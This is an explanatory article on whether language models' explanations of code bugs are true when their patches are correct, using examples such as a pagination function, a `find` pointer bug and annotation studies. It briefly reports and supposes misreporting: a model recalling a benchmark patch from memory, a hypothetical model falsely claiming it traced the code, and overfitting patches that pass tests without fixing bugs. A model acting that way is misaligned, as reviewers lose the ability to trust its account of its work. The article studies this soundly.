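# Correct patches and incorrect explanations when language models debug code

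## What counts as a correct patch and a correct explanation

Large language models now do much of the work of debugging, which means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. They usually return a patch, which is a change to the code, and an explanation of what was wrong with the old code. Programmers can check the patch by running tests, but the tests don't check the explanation, so a model can fix a bug and still misstate its cause. Any estimate of how often this happens depends on what counts as a correct patch and a correct explanation.

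Take a small invented case. A website shows a long list in pages, and this Python function should return the items on the last page:

```python
def last_page(items, size):
    rest = len(items) % size
    return items[-rest:]
```

The second line divides the number of items by the page size and keeps the remainder. The third returns that many items from the end of the list. With five items and pages of two, the remainder is 1 and the function correctly returns the fifth item. With the items 1, 2, 3, 4 and pages of two, it should return 3 and 4, but it returns all four items.

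Suppose a model changes the second line to `rest = len(items) % size or size`, which puts the page size in place of a zero remainder. The function now works for every list and every positive page size. The model adds an explanation:

> The line that computes `rest` is wrong for lists with an even number of items because its slice reaches back one page too far. The new line starts the slice at the last page.

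The patch is correct, but the explanation is wrong. The bug occurs with nine items in pages of three but not with four, so it doesn't depend on the list having an even length. The old function also returns the entire list, not one page too many. These are the same in the failing example only because that list is two pages long.

### From defect to failure

A program has usually gone wrong before anyone notices. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes a sequence that starts when a programmer leaves a defect in the code. When some input makes the program execute the defect, the result is an infection, Zeller's term for a wrong value in the program's state (the values of all its variables at one moment). The infection spreads through later steps until it causes a failure, which is a crash or wrong output that a user can observe.

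In `last_page`, the defect is that the second line doesn't handle a full last page. With four items and pages of two, the wrong state is that `rest` holds 0 instead of 2, the number of items on the last page. Minus zero is zero, so the slice starts at the beginning of the list, and the failure is an output of all four items. The root cause is the defect together with the condition that triggers it, a list that exactly fills its last page.

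The chain can also stop early, so, as Zeller puts it, having no failures does not imply having no defects. With five items in pages of two, the defective line runs but produces no wrong state. With two items in pages of two, it does produce one, since `rest` is 0 again, but the whole list is also the last page, so the output is right and no failure appears.

*Introduction to Debugging*, a chapter of the online textbook The Debugging Book, uses "fault" to mean the wrong state, while the survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) follows an IEEE standard and uses it to mean the defect in the code. The terms "defect", "wrong state" and "failure" avoid this ambiguity.

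A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A failing test shows only the last step in the chain from defect to wrong output, and the programmer has to work backwards to find the defect and the first wrong state. When a change makes the test pass, the programmer learns that the change breaks the chain somewhere for that input. A line that returns `[3, 4]` whenever the list is `[1, 2, 3, 4]` would make the test pass without removing the defect.

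The Debugging Book therefore sets two conditions for a diagnosis. It must explain how the failure came about (causality) and why the code is wrong (incorrectness). Meeting the second condition means that the fix it suggests also covers related failures. The special-case line for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is not based on any explanation of why the code is wrong.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair, the field that builds tools to write patches, call a patch *plausible* if the patched program passes the available tests. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines a *correct* patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". *ComPass* (2026) defines it as a plausible patch whose behaviour matches the developer's intended fix, and calls any other plausible patch *overfitting*. An overfitting patch can be subtler than the special-case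 line. For example, a patch that sets `rest` to 2 whenever the remainder is zero passes the originally failing test and works for all pages of two, but not for pages of three.

Running the tests shows only whether a patch is plausible. To judge whether it is correct, researchers often compare it with the *developer patch*, the fix that the project's own programmers accepted. The procedure in *T5APR* (2023), which presents a repair system, is typical. A patch counts as correct if it is identical to the developer patch or to an earlier tool's correct patch that has been through public review, or if the researchers judge that it behaves the same way as the developer patch. One author makes the comparison and consults another when unsure.

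A patch should be judged by its behaviour, because patches that look quite different can all be correct. *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) describes a bug in the Unix tool `find`. When a user asks for files less than two days old, the program prints files exactly two days old. One function moves a pointer past the minus sign in the user's request, so a second call to it misses the sign and misreads the request. A programmer can fix this correctly by saving and restoring the pointer, passing the function a copy, or moving the pointer back after the first call. Restoring the pointer only for "less than" requests is incorrect, because "more than" requests stay broken.

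Böhme and colleagues judged correctness by code review and called a patch plausible if it passed the one failing test. That is a weaker requirement than passing a project's whole test suite, so "plausible" does not mean quite the same thing in every study.

Much of the material for such studies comes from two collections of real bugs, Defects4J and SWE-bench Verified. Defects4J has 854 reproducible bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. Each comes with a test that fails before the developer's patch and passes after it, and the maintainers have removed unrelated changes from the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a set of 500 tasks screened by software developers, each built from a resolved GitHub issue in an open-source Python project. A model receives the issue text and the code, and its edit counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests, some for the issue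 and some for behaviour that should not change.

Solving a task on SWE-bench Verified thus takes only a plausible patch, and whether that patch is also correct depends on how good the tests are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that some tests in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind, cover so little that incomplete fixes pass, while others require details that the task never mentioned, so working fixes fail.

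### The claims inside an explanation

A survey form from Saarland University lists bug diagnosis and bug fixing as separate tasks, with an explanation as the output of the one and a repaired program as the output of the other. An explanation in turn makes several claims. *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* (2026) separates position (where the bug occurs), cause (why it occurs) and change (how the patch repairs it). Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, also want the conditions under which the failure arises, such as particular inputs or settings. It is worth keeping those conditions apart from the cause, which leaves four claims. Here they are for the pagination bug:

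| Claim | The model's explanation | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The line that computes `rest` | True |
| Trigger | A list with an even number of items | False: a list that fills its last page exactly |
| Mechanism | The slice reaches back one page too far | False: a zero remainder makes the slice return the whole list |
| Why the change works | The slice now starts at the last page | True, but it leaves out how |

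The last row is a common kind of statement, but it explains little. In his lecture slides *Fixing the Defect*, Zeller says that before applying a change, a programmer must understand how it will break the chain from defect to failure and how it will prevent other failures as well as the observed one. "The slice now starts at the last page" only restates the goal. A full explanation would mention that the new line replaces zero with the page size.

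*Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* grades gaps of this kind under completeness and errors under correctness. An explanation that gave the right line and mechanism but left out the trigger would be incomplete, though everything in it would be true. The even-length explanation is inaccurate because it contains two false claims, however much of the rest is right.

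According to Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging*, a diagnosis has to explain earlier observations and predict future ones. The even-length explanation fits the earlier observation, because four is even and the output was one page too long, but it fails on prediction. It implies that the old code handles nine items in pages of three, and running the old code on that input returns all nine. The passing test after the repair doesn't show whether the explanation is correct, since the same edit can follow from several explanations.

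### Accurate, faithful and grounded explanations

An explanation is *accurate* if its claims about the program are true. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to the patch, and *grounded* if its claims rest on evidence that the model inspected, such as code it read or tests it ran. A language model's explanation can easily have one or two of these properties without the rest. People tend to confuse the three because a careful human programmer's explanation of a fix usually has them all.

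OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task involving Django, a framework for building websites, whose login code queried the database even when there was no username. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and a fragment of its description, but none of Django's code. The model named the right file and function and reproduced the developer patch. Its explanation of the change was accurate but ungrounded, because it had no code to examine, and its reply described the patch as coming from memory. Such recall is one reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026.

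Suppose the same model is given this bug in an ordinary repair task, recalls the same patch, and writes that it found the problem by tracing the login call through the code. Every claim about Django would still be true, so a reader who checked the explanation against the code would find nothing wrong. The explanation would be accurate but unfaithful, because it misstates how the model found the patch.

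Conversely, if the even-length idea led the model to its patch for `last_page`, the explanation is faithful but false. It might even be grounded, in that the model ran the failing test and reasoned from the output, but one run provided too little evidence.

Here, an explanation is wrong if it is inaccurate, whether or not it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Faithfulness matters for learning how the model works, but it is much harder to establish because the developer patch and the tests contain no record of that reasoning. Authors also use "faithfulness" differently. Porbeck and colleagues use it for faithfulness to artifacts (the code, tests and error messages), which is closer to grounding.

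### The four outcomes

A patch can be correct or incorrect and its explanation accurate or inaccurate, which gives four combinations:

| | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct patch** | (a) The page-size patch, with the zero remainder as its reason | **(b) The case at issue:** the page-size patch, with even length as its reason |
| **Incorrect patch** | (c) The zero remainder as the reason, with a patch that only works for pages of two | (d) Wrong patch, wrong reason |

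Cell (b) has real examples. In *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, Camporese and Massacci (2025) used a Java function with a security flaw, an unchecked type conversion. They told GPT-3.5 that the flaw was four lines higher up, on a line that holds only a curly bracket. GPT-3.5 still produced the developer's fix, and its explanation described the mechanism correctly but placed the conversion on a line that does not contain it. One such case doesn't show how common the combination is.

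*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) gives the Defects4J bug Lang-12 as an example of cell (d). The program fails to check whether an array of characters is missing or empty. The repair system ThinkRepair produced an incorrect patch and an explanation that located the bug in a condition on two other variables.

In cell (c), if the patch does not remove the bug, any claim that it does is false, so an evaluator can call the explanation accurate only by judging the diagnosis separately from that claim.

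The wrong-explanation rate among correct patches is *b* / (*a* + *b*), where each letter is the number of cases in its cell. This excludes the bottom row, which counts incorrect patches. Suppose a model repairs 60 of 100 bugs correctly and gives wrong explanations for 6 of those. Its other 40 patches are incorrect, and 34 of them come with wrong explanations. Forty per cent of all its explanations are wrong, but the rate among correct patches is 6 in 60, or 10 per cent. If 20 of the incorrect patches pass the tests, and 17 of those come with wrong explanations, the rate among plausible patches (all those that pass the tests) is 23 in 80, or about 29 per cent.

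An error in cell (b) can go unnoticed both on a benchmark and in human review. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified scores only the edit, so even an absurd explanation doesn't affect the score. A human reviewer can read the explanation, and would probably notice if it blamed a curly bracket for a bug caused by an unchecked conversion. The even-length explanation is harder to catch, because it agrees with the failing test and comes with a patch that works. The reviewer would have to think of running the old code on nine items in pages of three. The Debugging Book advises programmers to commit the diagnosis to the project's records with the fix, so an explanation that gets past the reviewer may well be what the next programmer reads about that function.

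## Why a correct patch does not show that its explanation is true

A patch can be correct in every respect while the explanation that comes with it is false. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A patch score depends only on the changed program.
2. The same change can follow from accounts of the failure that contradict each other.
3. So two submissions with the same change get the same score, even if one explanation is true and the other is false.

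A patch score can be any verdict on the code, whether it comes from tests, a comparison with the developer patch, a code review, or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. If reviewers mark a submission down for its explanation, they are scoring the explanation as well as the code. The first premise is therefore close to a definition, and the argument depends mostly on the second.

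A stricter patch score catches some false explanations, because some of them lead to bad code. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* gives the example of JacksonCore-8, a Defects4J bug in which a method returns text without checking that it exists. The repair system ThinkRepair treated returning the text as the mistake. Its patch passed the tests but was incorrect, so a reviewer who rejects the patch also discards the explanation. Another system, ReInFix, identified the missing check and wrote a correct patch. But when a false explanation leads to a correct patch, no further test or review of that patch will expose it.

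The argument shows that this can happen, and leaves open how often it does.

### Two accounts of one bug

The `find` bug from the study by Böhme and colleagues illustrates the second premise. When a user requests recent files with `-mtime -2`, the program misses the minus sign. The options `-mtime +2` (more than two days old) and `-mtime 2` (exactly two days old) give the same result.

These are the steps that matter, in simplified form:

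```c
timearg = argv[*arg_ptr];
get_comp_type(&timearg, &comp);
get_relative_timestamp(timearg, ...);
```

`timearg` is a pointer, a variable that holds a position in memory. At first it points to the minus sign in `-2`. The function `get_comp_type` reads the character at that position and treats a minus as "less than", a plus as "more than" and anything else as "exactly". If it finds a sign, it also moves the pointer one character forward.

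The program calls `get_comp_type` twice, once in the second line above and again inside `get_relative_timestamp`, which works out the date to compare files with. By the second call, `timearg` points to the 2. `get_comp_type` finds no sign there, so the program looks for files that are exactly two days old.

Böhme and colleagues list four correct repairs. The developer patch saves `timearg` and restores it after the first call to `get_comp_type`. Another repair moves `timearg` back after that call, and the other two each give one of the two functions a copy of the original pointer. They also ran an automatic repair tool on the bug, which replaced `timearg` in the third line with `argv[*arg_ptr]`, the user's original argument. They judged this patch correct too.

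Now suppose a model submits the tool's patch with the following explanation, which is invented for illustration:

> `get_relative_timestamp` moves `timearg` past the sign while it reads the number of days. When `get_comp_type` then checks `timearg`, the sign is gone. Passing `argv[*arg_ptr]` instead leaves `timearg` where it was.

This account gets the order of the calls wrong and names a function that can't move `timearg`. In C, a function receives its own copy of each argument, so it can move the caller's pointer only if the caller passes the pointer's address. The `&` in front of `timearg` does this in the second line, but the third line has no `&`.

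Still, the patch follows sensibly from the explanation. If `get_relative_timestamp` did move `timearg`, giving the function something else to move would be a reasonable repair. The patched program is the same whichever explanation led the model to the patch, so tests of it give the same results either way.

The bug report doesn't settle the matter either. Both accounts imply that the program misses the sign, so both predict that `-2`, `+2` and `2` will give the same result. They differ about what `timearg` points to partway through the run:

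| Moment in the old program, run with `-mtime -2` | Recorded diagnosis | Invented account |
|---|---|---|
| Before either function runs | `-2` | `-2` |
| Just before the call to `get_relative_timestamp` | `2` | `-2` |
| Just after that call | `2` | `2` |

A programmer can stop the old program in a debugger just before it calls `get_relative_timestamp` and print `timearg`. The value is `2`, which refutes the invented explanation of the `find` bug. The even-length explanation of the pagination bug was easier to refute, because the programmer only had to run the old code on a new input. For the `find` bug, the programmer has to inspect a variable inside the old program, and a score for the new program's behaviour doesn't include that check.

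Debian's later copy of the source file, *parser.c*, contains the developer's fix and a comment next to the restored pointer. The comment correctly says that `get_comp_type` will have moved `timearg`. The file would have compiled to the same program if the comment had been false.

An evaluator also cannot infer the diagnosis from the lines that a patch changes. The developer patch for this bug only adds new lines. In the experiment that Böhme and colleagues ran with programmers, 200 of 290 patches (69 per cent) changed at least one statement mentioned in the diagnosis, and the other 90 changed none. *How Developers Debug Software*, by Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, gives memory leaks as one reason for this difference. The diagnosis names the statements that cause the leak, but a patch can release the memory almost anywhere in the program.

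### What two separate scores leave open

An evaluator could score explanations separately from patches and publish the share of each that is correct. These two shares limit how many correct patches could have wrong explanations, but the possible range is usually wide.

Let *p* be the share of bugs for which the model's patch is correct, and *e* the share for which its explanation is correct. The share with a correct patch and a wrong explanation then lies between these limits:

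max(0, *p* − *e*) and min(*p*, 1 − *e*)

The lower limit applies when as many correct explanations as possible come with correct patches, and the upper limit applies when as few as possible do.

Take 100 bugs with the illustrative values *p* = 0.70 and *e* = 0.43, so that 70 patches and 43 explanations are correct. If all 43 correct explanations come with correct patches, the other 27 correct patches have wrong explanations. At the other extreme, all 30 incorrect patches come with correct explanations. Only 13 correct patches then have correct explanations, and the other 57 have wrong ones. The share of bugs with a correct patch and a wrong explanation is therefore between 0.27 and 0.57.

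Between 39 and 81 per cent of the 70 correct patches had wrong explanations. If the correctness of a patch were unrelated to the correctness of its explanation, this share would be 57 per cent, the same as among all explanations.

The limits are much closer together when nearly all explanations are correct. With *p* = 0.70 and *e* = 0.95, at most 5 of the 70 correct patches can have wrong explanations, or about 7 per cent. But whenever *e* is at least as large as *p*, the lower limit is zero, so the totals can't show that any correct patch had a wrong explanation. The calculation requires both totals to come from the same submissions, so it can't combine a patch score from one benchmark with an explanation score from another.

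### When a correct patch is good evidence

A correct patch doesn't prove its explanation, but it can still make the explanation more likely to be true. Bayes' rule says by how much. Write *T* for "the explanation is true" and *C* for "the patch is correct":

P(*T* | *C*) = P(*C* | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(*C* | *T*) P(*T*) + P(*C* | not *T*) P(not *T*)]

P(*T* | *C*), the probability that the explanation is true given that the patch is correct, depends heavily on P(*C* | not *T*), how often the model writes a correct patch when its explanation is wrong.

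Suppose that half of a model's explanations are true, and that 90 per cent of the true ones come with a correct patch. The table shows what a correct patch then tells us for three illustrative values of P(*C* | not *T*):

| Wrong explanations that come with a correct patch | Probability that the explanation is true, given a correct patch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

A correct patch is strong evidence that the model's explanation is true in the first row, but it is no evidence in the last row, because there the model repairs the bug equally often whether or not its explanation is true.

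How strongly a correct patch supports its explanation depends on the bug. In *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues describe a crash in the search program `grep`. The program sets aside too little memory for an array, writes past the array's end, and crashes later in a distant part of the code. One correct fix is to set aside more memory. Someone who thought the defect was at the crash site would be unlikely to make that change, so a correct patch is good evidence that its author found the right place. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the explanation, such as why the array grows so large.

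They also describe a crash in `find` when the program uses a null pointer, which points to nothing. One correct fix is to check for a null pointer first. Programmers routinely add such checks, and a model could easily add one without knowing why the pointer is null. A correct patch is therefore little evidence that the model's explanation of the null pointer is right. The same is true of a memorised fix, which a model can reproduce whether or not its explanation is correct.

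Related measurements give some idea of how strongly a correct patch supports its explanation in practice. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to repair 832 bugs from Defects4J. In one part of the study, the models also had to write new tests for each bug. A test was valid if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' fixed version. To write a valid test, a model needs some idea of what triggers the bug and what the program should do instead.

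When patches from DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, passed the developers' tests, 50.0 per cent of the new tests that came with them were valid, compared with 25.8 per cent when the patches failed. Overall, 34.6 per cent of the model's tests were valid, or odds of about 0.53 to 1. Learning that a patch passed raises the odds to 1 to 1, a factor of about 1.9. The corresponding factor is 9 in the first row of the table above and 1.5 in the second, so a passing patch was fairly weak evidence that a test was valid.

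These numbers apply to explanations only by analogy, because they describe tests rather than explanations, and the patches were plausible but may not all have been correct. Cai and colleagues found the same direction of association for all three models, but between 45.7 and 67.7 per cent of the new tests that came with passing patches were still invalid.

Failed repairs also suggest that diagnosis matters. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of bugs introduced by earlier changes to a program, attributes 44.07 per cent of failed repairs to a wrong diagnosis. This figure doesn't show that a model with a wrong diagnosis rarely produces a correct patch, because it covers only failures. Estimating P(*C* | not *T*) would also require counting the wrong diagnoses behind successful repairs.

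### Whether reliable repair requires understanding

One might object that a model couldn't repair many unfamiliar bugs unless it understood them, since luck might explain a few correct patches but probably not hundreds. On this view, a good repair record is a reason to trust the model's explanations too.

Even if a model with a good record does represent the causes of the bugs it repairs, it writes the explanation as a separate piece of text, which may not match what it represents. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. When asked to evaluate incorrect instructions, five models overwhelmingly classified them as wrong. When asked to write code with the same instructions, the models followed them and made more errors. So a model that gets something right in one task may not get it right in another. The study compared judgements with code, so it doesn't show how often a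 correct patch comes with an incorrect explanation.

Repairing a bug also takes less understanding than explaining it. The recorded diagnosis and the invented account of the `find` bug agree that the program checks for the sign after `timearg` has moved past it, and that passing the original argument to `get_relative_timestamp` solves the problem. A model needs to know only these two things to write the patch. The accounts differ on what moved `timearg`, but the patch works either way. A correct patch therefore supports only what the accounts that lead to it have in common.

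A model may not need to see the failure to produce a plausible patch. For 404 of the Defects4J bugs, Cai and colleagues could compare inputs with and without a failing test. GPT-5 produced a plausible patch for 149 of these bugs from an input with no failing test. The code alone was evidently enough to suggest a change, but any explanation of the particular failure would have been a guess.

Coding agents, which work over many steps, give further evidence that a model can produce a successful patch while making false claims about the program. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before each action, in 400 runs by four reasoning models on SWE-bench Pro. A language model extracted an average of 191 checkable claims per run about the task and the original code. An agent built on the same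 language model then checked each claim against the code, the task statement and the documentation of any libraries involved.

At least 9.6 per cent of the claims were false. Of the 212 runs that solved their task, 96.7 per cent contained at least one false claim. Many of the false claims did no harm, because the agent later corrected itself or the patch didn't depend on them. The 96.7 per cent figure covers false claims anywhere in a long working text, so it doesn't measure how often the final explanation was wrong. A run counted as solved if it passed the benchmark's tests, so some of the patches may be incorrect.

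The same study partly supports the objection. Wang and colleagues traced two thirds of the 188 incorrect patches to false claims, so misunderstanding does lead to bad repairs. But only about one in 26 of the false claims in the failed runs caused a defect in the patch. A patch tests the few claims it depends on, and an explanation may well contain others.

### Whether a bug has one true explanation

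Another objection is that no bug has a single true explanation, so calling one explanation right and another wrong is arbitrary. This is partly right. According to counterfactual accounts of causation, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Debugging tools can apply this idea by copying some variable values from a failing run into a passing run, letting it continue, and checking whether the failure appears. If it does, those values help to cause the failure.

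By this standard, the failure in `find` has many causes. It wouldn't have occurred if the user had left out the minus sign, if the program hadn't made the first call to `get_comp_type`, if that call hadn't moved the pointer, or if a later line had moved it back. Which of these counts as the defect depends on what the program is supposed to do. The user's minus sign is a cause but not a defect, because `find` is supposed to accept it.

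But the counterfactual test can also rule out explanations. If the invented account were true, passing a copy of `timearg` to `get_comp_type` wouldn't fix the bug, because `get_relative_timestamp` would already have moved the pointer past the sign. Yet this is one of the four correct patches, so the account is false. One correct patch can therefore refute an explanation that is consistent with another correct patch.

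Two different explanations of a bug can both be true. In another `grep` bug from the same experiment, the program skips exactly the files that the user asked it to search. One part of the code sets a flag that reverses the result of a file-name check, and another part reverses the result again. Böhme and colleagues report that some participants removed the second reversal, while others changed the flag. One programmer might say that the second reversal is unnecessary, and another might say that the flag is. Both would be right, because the bug comes from the conflict between the two.

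Explanations can also differ in how much they say, and in whether they describe the program's behaviour, its variables or its design. These statements are all about the `find` bug:

| Statement | Assessment |
|---|---|
| `find` ignores the sign in `-mtime -2`. | True, but it only describes the failure |
| The program looks for the sign after `timearg` has moved past it. | True but incomplete, because it doesn't say what moved the pointer |
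| The first call to `get_comp_type` moves `timearg`, and nothing moves it back before the second. | True, in terms of variables and calls |
| `get_comp_type` both reads the sign and skips it, and the code that calls it doesn't allow for the skipping. | True, in terms of design |
| `get_relative_timestamp` moves `timearg` past the sign. | False |

The first four explanations can all be true of the same run. The last conflicts with the third because they imply different values for `timearg` at the same moment. An evaluator can therefore accept several explanations of a bug and still reject one that contradicts what the program does.

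Professional programmers also agree about diagnoses more than the objection suggests. Böhme and colleagues asked eleven professional software engineers and one researcher to debug 27 real bugs in the C programs `find` and `grep`. For each bug, participants received a short report, the source code and a failing test, and had to point out the faulty code, explain how the error came about and write a patch. They spent 29 working days in total. Böhme and colleagues then combined the explanations of each bug into one diagnosis. The resulting dataset is called DBGBench.

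On average, about 10 of the 12 participants (85 per cent) gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug. Those who gave that diagnosis were on average very confident in it, while those who differed were only slightly confident in theirs. Participants agreed less about repairs. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix differed in concept from the developer patch.

The participants could have agreed and still been wrong. They all worked from the same report and failing test, which could have led them to the same mistake, and the researchers built the combined diagnosis from the participants' own answers. The bugs also came from only two programs. But twelve people working separately would be unlikely to have agreed so often if explaining a bug were mostly a matter of taste.

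Their patches were less reliable. Of the 290 they submitted, 282 (97 per cent) passed the failing test, but only 182 (63 per cent) passed the researchers' code review. Of the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked, 22 only partly fixed the bug, 19 treated the symptom and 7 changed something they should have left alone, such as a third-party library.

Böhme and colleagues don't report how many correct patches came with a diagnosis that differed from the combined one. With *p* = 0.63 and *e* = 0.85, the limits given earlier put these patches at between 0 and 15 per cent of all cases, or at most about 24 per cent of the correct patches. The same limits imply that in at least 22 per cent of cases, a participant agreed with the combined diagnosis but wrote an incorrect patch.

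These limits are approximate. The 85 per cent is an average over bugs, while the 63 per cent pools all the patches, and the number of patches varied from bug to bug. DBGBench's *Using Participant Patches* explains that participants had to attempt only 80 per cent of the bugs, and that some dropped out after a few. A differing diagnosis may also have been true. The limits apply to people, and language models could do better or worse.

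The only direct comparison between diagnosis and patch correctness in this work is of time spent. In the earlier manuscript, Böhme and colleagues report that participants who submitted a correct patch had spent about five minutes (25 per cent) longer on the diagnosis than those whose patch was incorrect. This fits the idea that careful diagnosis helps with repair, but time spent on a diagnosis doesn't show that it was right. They also count fewer patches as correct in the manuscript (170 of 291) than in the final paper, so the difference might change under the later classification. DBGBench includes each participant's diagnosis and patch, which other researchers could use to work out how often people's correct patches come with incorrect diagnoses.

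## How often repair systems explain bugs wrongly

In studies where people graded language models' explanations of bugs, the share they found wrong ranges from 2 to 88 per cent. The bugs, models and grading rules differed, so the figures can't be averaged into one rate. Most of the figures cover explanations of every patch, correct or not, so they don't measure how often correct patches come with wrong explanations. One study, of feedback on students' programs, reports enough data to put limits on a similar rate.

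### A set of 1,756 graded explanations

The largest collection of graded examples comes from *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, whose researchers needed them to test an automatic detector. They reran three repair systems on known bugs and collected about 2,180 responses. Removing incomplete and duplicate responses left 1,756, each with a patch and an explanation.

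Two of the systems use CodeLlama 13B, a fairly small open model. ThinkRepair shows the model worked examples of repairs and gives it test results so it can try again. MORepair trains the model further on code changes and the reasons for them. The third system, ReInFix, is an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and searches the project for useful material, such as variables and past changes.

Two annotators with three to five years' experience of programming and program repair independently judged each explanation. They saw the buggy program, bug report, failing tests and developer patch, along with the model's explanation and patch. If they disagreed or one was unsure, a third, more experienced annotator joined the discussion until they reached a verdict. Each judgement took about three minutes on average, and the annotation took 178 hours in total.

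They found 1,217 of the 1,756 explanations wrong, or 69.3 per cent. The rates for the three systems are far apart:

| System | Explanations | Wrong overall | Wrong on Defects4J | Wrong on other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 431 | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| MORepair | 614 | 70.7% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| ReInFix | 711 | 57.1% | 57.2% | 56.1% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many explanations each system contributed, and the comparison between systems depends on which bugs they explained. MORepair leads ThinkRepair by 17 points overall but by 9 on Defects4J, because more than half of MORepair's explanations were for bugs outside Defects4J, where it did better. Even on Defects4J, the two systems may not have explained the same bugs, since ThinkRepair contributed 369 explanations and MORepair 281.

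Defects4J is old enough that models may have seen its bugs in training. The other bugs given to ThinkRepair and ReInFix come from a collection that researchers assembled after the models' training data ended. Both systems had nearly the same error rate on the new bugs as on the old ones, so remembering bugs from training doesn't seem to have helped their explanations much. But the results for the new collection included only 62 explanations from ThinkRepair and 41 from ReInFix, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

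### How far the annotators agreed

Two people who label explanations at random will agree some of the time, especially if most of their labels are the same. Researchers allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

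The annotators of the 1,756 explanations reached a kappa of 0.78. The paper doesn't give their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, but it can be estimated. If each annotator called 69.3 per cent of the explanations wrong, they would agree by chance on 0.693² + 0.307², or about 57 per cent. A kappa of 0.78 then means they agreed on about 91 per cent and disagreed on roughly 160 explanations.

The paper calls this agreement "substantial", although the scale in its supplement puts 0.78 near the top of "moderate". The disagreements are too few to account for the result. Even if every disputed explanation were correct, about 60 per cent of all the explanations would still be wrong.

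### What the annotators counted as wrong

High agreement shows that the annotators applied much the same standard, but they may not have judged the accuracy of the diagnosis alone. The paper illustrates a correct label with Cli-19, a Defects4J bug in which a program that reads command-line options drops some of its input. The developers fixed it by moving the line that saves the input out of a conditional block. The annotators labeled MORepair's explanation correct because it "correctly describes the bug and how to fix it".

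If a correct explanation has to include the right fix, one that correctly describes the bug but includes a bad fix may count as wrong. In the table of four outcomes, that would move cases from (c), an accurate explanation with an incorrect patch, to (d), where both are wrong. It would raise the overall rate of wrong explanations without changing the rate among correct patches.

The annotators could also see the model's patch. They may have judged an explanation more harshly after reading a bad patch, or overlooked a mistake in the explanation when the patch was identical to the developers'. The second effect would hide some correct patches with wrong explanations, the cases that matter most here.

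The paper's worked examples include JacksonCore-8, the missing check described earlier. ThinkRepair's response to it is a case of outcome (d), and ReInFix's is a case of outcome (a).

The other example is Lang-40, a bug in a Java function that looks for one piece of text inside another and is supposed to ignore capitalization. The function converts both texts to capitals and compares them. ThinkRepair's explanation was that the line doing this will cause a stack overflow for some inputs. A stack overflow is a crash that usually happens when a function calls itself too many times, and this function doesn't call itself. The annotators marked the explanation wrong.

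The patch for Lang-40 is probably incorrect too, though the paper doesn't state whether it is. Java converts the German letter ß to "SS" in uppercase, so the old function reports that "ß" contains "SS". ThinkRepair's patch keeps the uppercase comparison and adds a lowercase one. The function returns true if either finds a match, so it still returns this false match. Lang-40 therefore seems to be a case of (d), like Lang-12.

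None of these examples pairs a correct patch with a wrong explanation. The paper presents wrong explanations mainly as a warning sign of bad repairs, and its examples may reflect that focus, so they can't show how rare the combination is.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the 1,756 patches were correct, so readers can't calculate the limits derived earlier from separate patch and explanation scores. ThinkRepair gave only 54 correct explanations, so 55 correct patches out of 431 would put the lower limit on correct patches with incorrect explanations above zero. MORepair would need 181 correct patches out of 614, and ReInFix 306 out of 711. The researchers have released their dataset, so others could grade the patches and count the cases in each of the four outcomes.

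CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The 69.3 per cent figure comes from three systems built on older models, and systems built on newer models may do considerably better.

### Separate grades for location, cause and change

*Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a much smaller set of bugs. It used 18 faulty programs for quantum computers, written in Python with the Qiskit library. Every prompt included the code, a description of the bug and the expected behaviour. Some also included the program's error output, the results of mutation analysis, or both. Mutation analysis makes many small changes to a program and records how each one affects the tests.

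GPT-5 wrote five patches with explanations for each program and prompt. Two of the researchers graded the explanation of the first patch, which gave 72 explanations in all. They judged its account of the location, the cause and the change separately. The table shows the number of programs, out of 18, for which GPT-5 succeeded:

| Information added to the prompt | At least one of five patches passed | Correct location | Correct cause | Correct change |
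|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12 | 14 | 7 |
| Error output | 16 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Mutation results | 15 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Both | 17 | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Across all four prompts, GPT-5 gave the wrong cause in 21 of 72 explanations (29 per cent) and the wrong location equally often. It described the change wrongly in 44 (61 per cent).

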